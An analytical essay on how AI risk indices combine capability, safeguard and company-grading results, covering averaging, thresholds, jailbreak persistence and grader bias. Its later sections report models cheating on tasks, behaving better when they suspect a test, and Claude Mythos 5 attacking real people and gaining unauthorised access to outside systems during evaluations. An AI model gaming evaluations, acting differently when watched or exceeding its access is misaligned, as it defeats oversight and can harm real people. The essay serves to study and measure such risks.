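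Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, publishes separate risk indices for cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Each index combines a capability score with a safety score, which measures how well the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest index of any model so far had risen over the past year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. This running maximum can never fall, even when safer models are released, but it is still a reasonable summary of many models because an attacker can choose the most useful one.

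The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. For the July edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas such as risk assessment and governance, and gave letter grades. The institute converts these to numbers from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages the experts' grades within each area, and then averages the six areas.

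| Company | Overall score | Best area | Worst area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D− | F |

The 37 indicators include the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks, so anyone who averaged the two indices would count those tests twice.

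Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas and gives each its own results, without an overall score. These are three of its results for recent models:

| Model | Chemical misuse: attempts that broke the safeguards | Biological misuse: attempts that broke the safeguards | Runs in which the model cheated on an ordinary task |
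|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

### Why an average can mislead

Suppose models D and E each have scores for six hazards, where 100 is the most dangerous. Model D scores 30 on all six. Model E scores 16 on five and 100 on the sixth.

| Summary | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30 | 30 |
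| Second-power mean | 30 | 43 |
| Fourth-power mean | 30 | 64 |
| Maximum | 30 | 100 |

A fourth-power mean raises each score to the fourth power, averages the results and takes the fourth root. For Model E, that is the fourth root of (5 × 16⁴ + 100⁴) / 6, or 64. Higher powers bring the result closer to the model's highest score.

In a poll average, an error in one poll can offset an error in another, but Model E's five low scores don't offset its 100. If the 100 is for hacking, the model's refusal to help with chemical weapons doesn't protect a power grid.

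An average would be right if the scores measured expected harm in a common unit. An insurer adds up the expected losses from fire, theft and flood, which would give both D and E a total of 180. But test scores are rarely proportional to harm. A model that supplies half the steps for making a pathogen probably does much less than half the harm of one that supplies them all. Raising the scores to a power is a crude way to allow for this. With the fourth power, one score of 100 counts as much as 123 scores of 30. Nobody has measured which power is right, so the builder must choose.

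The maximum avoids that choice, but noise tends to push it too high. If a model's true score is 30 on all six hazards and each measurement has a standard error of 5, the highest of the six will average about 36. With twelve hazards it will average about 38, so adding tests would make every model look more dangerous. The maximum also treats equal scores on different tests as equally bad. Applied to the six tests in the Risk Index, it could rank a model that is merely overconfident about academic questions as more dangerous than one that helps with virology.

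Ranking by the worst score can also fail to separate the models or companies at the bottom. In the Future of Life Institute's table, six of the nine companies have an F as their worst grade, so this method would tie Meta with Mistral.

### The case for a plain average

A plain average of six scores is easy to recompute and interpret, since a 6-point change on any test moves the index by 1 point. It also involves no choice of power to defend, much as Decision Desk HQ has no weights to defend because it treats all polls alike.

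The average is also more stable than the maximum. In the example with a standard error of 5, the average would vary by about 2.0 points from one round of testing to the next, and the maximum by about 3.2. A less stable index would produce more false alarms, and readers would learn to ignore it.

These are good reasons to publish an average, but not to publish it alone. Printing the highest score next to it would distinguish D from E ("30, highest 30" and "30, highest 100") without making the index harder to check. It would also improve developers' incentives, because under a plain average a developer can make up for a dangerous result with easy improvements on other tests.

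Averaging across risk areas seems easier to justify for companies than for models. A company's record in six areas may partly reflect one underlying quality, how seriously its leaders take safety, in which case averaging reduces noise. A model's ability to hack and its overconfidence have much less in common.

### Thresholds

Danger often depends on whether a capability has passed some threshold. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, describes this threshold as a gate beyond which a particular actor can feasibly cause a particular harm. The actor's money, skills and equipment bring it closer to the gate, and AI may bring it closer still. The same model could take a well-equipped laboratory past the gate and leave a novice far short of it.

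Biology shows how much the choice of task matters. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, had people without scientific training write protocols for recovering a virus. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, those who used a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who used only the internet. But CSIS cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the whole process. A single biology score would hide this difference, and so would a threshold that didn't specify the actor and the task.

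Election forecasters convert a candidate's poll average into a probability of winning, which takes the error in the average into account. Someone building a risk index can similarly convert a model's score on a hazard into a probability that its true score is above the danger threshold. If a model scores 46, the threshold is 50, and the standard error is 5, that probability is about 21%.

The chance that at least one hazard is above its threshold grows with the number of hazards, unless their errors are identical. If all six hazards had scores of 46 and independent errors, the chance would be about 76%. If all six had the same error, it would stay at 21%, the chance for a single hazard. The average would be 46 in both cases, so a reader who saw only that it was below 50 could miss the risk.

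This requires someone to set the thresholds first. The Future of Life Institute reports that the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks are rarely quantitative. Election forecasters don't have this problem because electoral law defines what counts as winning.

### Capability and safeguards

A model can be very capable of causing harm and still refuse to help with it. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply:

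risk = capability × share of harmful requests that get past the safeguards.

| Invented model | Capability | Share that gets past | Risk with safeguards | Risk without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 80 | 10% | 8 | 80 |
| H | 20 | 100% | 20 | 20 |

Model H is riskier with safeguards, but without them Model G is four times as risky as Model H. Both columns are useful because a model may be used without its safeguards. Users who download a model's weights can often train the refusals away, and so can anyone who steals the weights. A company's own staff may also use a model before it has its final safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI completed external testing only after a period of broad internal use.

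Published evaluation results cover models both with and without safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that evaluators normally run cybersecurity tests without the safeguards that released models have. Gray Swan's chemical and biological benchmarks test the safeguards themselves. Combining the two kinds of result as one measurement in an index would be like averaging the answers to two different poll questions.

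A partial remedy is to choose the version of a result that fits the purpose, as Silver Bulletin does with registered and likely voters. An index builder could use results with safeguards in place to measure the risk of misuse by the public, and results without them to measure the risk from theft or internal use. But an index builder can't convert one kind of result to the other by subtracting an average gap, as one might with a pollster's two question wordings. Removing the safeguards adds 72 points to Model G's risk and nothing to Model H's, so the average gap would be wrong for both. The evaluator has to run each model under both conditions.

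The share that gets past also depends on how often an attacker tries. Gray Swan reports the chance of breaking the safeguards in a single attempt. If attempts were independent, its chemical results would imply these chances of at least one success:

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |

Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are harder to get past the safeguards than others and attackers learn from their failures. But the table shows why a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. UK AISI instead measures how much effort a jailbreak takes, and found that experts needed 40 times as much to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. It also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. An index that scored both models as "broken" would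 miss the improvement, but reporting only the improvement might suggest that the newer model was secure.

### Reporting each danger separately

Given these problems, several organisations don't combine the dangers. UK AISI charts cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy and safeguards separately, and warns that its report isn't meant for comparing specific models. Gray Swan does allow comparisons between models, one benchmark at a time.

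Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* goes further and makes a written argument for each threat. For the threat of a misaligned model causing serious harm, it makes eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. This format is better for explaining how capability, intention and safeguards interact, but readers can't easily compare different companies' arguments. Anthropic is also assessing its own models, so an averager would have to treat its conclusion like a partisan poll.

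Readers of separate results still need an averager's other methods. Gray Swan's tracker has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. A reader who averaged all the available results for each model would repeat the mistake that put Model A ahead of Model B.

People still look for one number when results are published separately, and journalists will choose which results to put first if the publisher doesn't. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, based its headline on the cheating benchmark alone. Cheating rates on that benchmark ran from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

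A good compromise would show each hazard with its threshold and both safeguard conditions, and put the highest score and the average at the top.

### Expert graders as pollsters

Experts who grade companies have house effects too, since some are stricter than others. If the same experts grade all nine companies in an area, a strict one lowers every company's grade about equally and the ranking doesn't change. Comparisons between areas are less reliable, because not every expert graded every area. The Future of Life Institute reports that existential safety is the weakest area across the industry. That is probably true, since six companies failed it, but a strict set of graders would also lower the grades there.

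Changes in who does the grading also affect comparisons over time. Suppose one expert gives grades 0.7 lower than the others, roughly the difference between a B and a C+. If a new expert with average standards replaces them, every company's score rises by 0.1 in an area with seven graders and by 0.23 in an area with three. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is 0.02 below the value of a C+, so a change like this could easily alter its letter grade. The institute's report lists OpenAI's grade as a C in its table of results and a C+ in the text.

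OpenAI had a C+ in the winter 2025 edition. Its grade has since fallen slightly, but the panel has also gained a member, and the institute has added two indicators to the current harms area, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. The fall could therefore come from changes in the company, the panel or the indicators.

The usual correction would estimate each expert's strictness from the companies that several experts had graded. Only the institute's staff could do this, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. They could publish the adjusted scores without naming anyone. They could also have the new panel grade a few of last edition's evidence files, which would show how much of a change in scores came from the change of panel.

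Graders can differ in how they weigh the indicators as well as in how strict they are. The institute sets no fixed weights, so two experts who agree on all the facts can still disagree on the grade. For example, several companies have moved into military work, but the reviewers explicitly weighed it only in Anthropic's case. Adding the same amount to all of an expert's grades can't correct for this. That would take fixed weights or a separate grade for each indicator. The institute acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistency.

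All seven experts also work from the same evidence, much of which the companies chose to disclose. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. If a company has good practices that it doesn't publish, every expert will tend to grade it too low, and adding more experts won't correct the error.

### Models that suspect a test

A major problem for risk indices is that models increasingly notice when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of episodes in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

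A model that notices a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema defines evaluation invariance as how consistently a model behaves whether or not it believes it is being tested. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic's investigators found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three other recent models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

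An invented example shows how this could affect an index. Suppose two versions of a model both cheat on 20% of tasks in real use, but on only 5% when they suspect they are being tested. The older version suspects this in 30% of tests and the newer one in 90%.

| Version | Tests it suspects | Cheating rate in tests | Cheating rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 30% | 15.5% | 20% |
| Newer | 90% | 6.5% | 20% |

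The measured rate falls by more than half, though users would notice no difference.

All evaluators could share this error. They tend to build safety tests from similar parts, such as an isolated computer, an invented company and a tempting opportunity to misbehave, so a model that has learned to recognise one evaluator's tests will probably recognise the others'. If every evaluator measures 6.5%, there are no differences between them for the house-effect method to correct, and averaging more results doesn't remove a shared error. AI evaluation also has no equivalent of an election result that would reveal the mistake.

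Evaluators could try to measure the effect by comparing runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. But when the model suspects a test in 96% of runs, only 4% are left for comparison. Those runs are also likely to involve the tasks that look least like tests, so the two groups would differ in more than suspicion. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down, which is why Anthropic's investigators looked at internal states.

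The direction of the error can vary too. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unrelated to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. This belief seems to have made its behaviour worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people.

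Accidents like this one are the closest equivalent to an election result because their consequences are real. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its testing and training, and confirmed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In each, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. These cases are useful for studying what went wrong, but four are far too few to calibrate an index.

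### What a fall in a risk index means

Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about the reason, which could be better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. The scores alone can't show whether newer models are safer, because either would reduce the aggression measured in tests.

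Several other changes can lower an index too:

| What happened | Example | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|
| One danger grew while others shrank | Five scores fall from 30 to 20 and one rises from 30 to 60 | Average falls from 30 to 26.7 |
| The model suspects tests more often | From 30% of tests to 90% | Measured cheating falls from 15.5% to 6.5% |
| The monitor misses more | True cheating stays at 10%, but detection falls from 90% to 60% | Reported cheating falls from 9% to 6% |
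| Safeguards improved, but not the model underneath | Share that gets past Model G's safeguards falls from 10% to 5% | Risk falls from 8 to 4 with safeguards, and stays at 80 without them |

UK AISI describes its counts of cheating as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some attempts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the institute's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. If so, monitors may catch a smaller share of newer models' misbehaviour, which would bias comparisons between generations in the newer models' favour.

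A fall in the index means that the average result on the index's tests, under the conditions used, improved. The fall is better evidence of a safer model if every hazard's score fell, the tests and graders stayed the same, and the results without safeguards also improved. Evidence that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect it is being tested would help most, but it is the hardest to get.

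A fall in the index doesn't show that the worst danger shrank or that AI as a whole became safer. An index of one model's behaviour doesn't measure how much people use the model. If a model causes harm half as often per task but people give it three times as many tasks, the total harm rises by half. Older, less safe models may also remain available.

A rise in measured risk is harder to explain away than a fall, at least on tests of behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it believed the situation was simulated. Bad behaviour in a test shows at least that the model is capable of it, whereas good behaviour in a test the model recognised is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.
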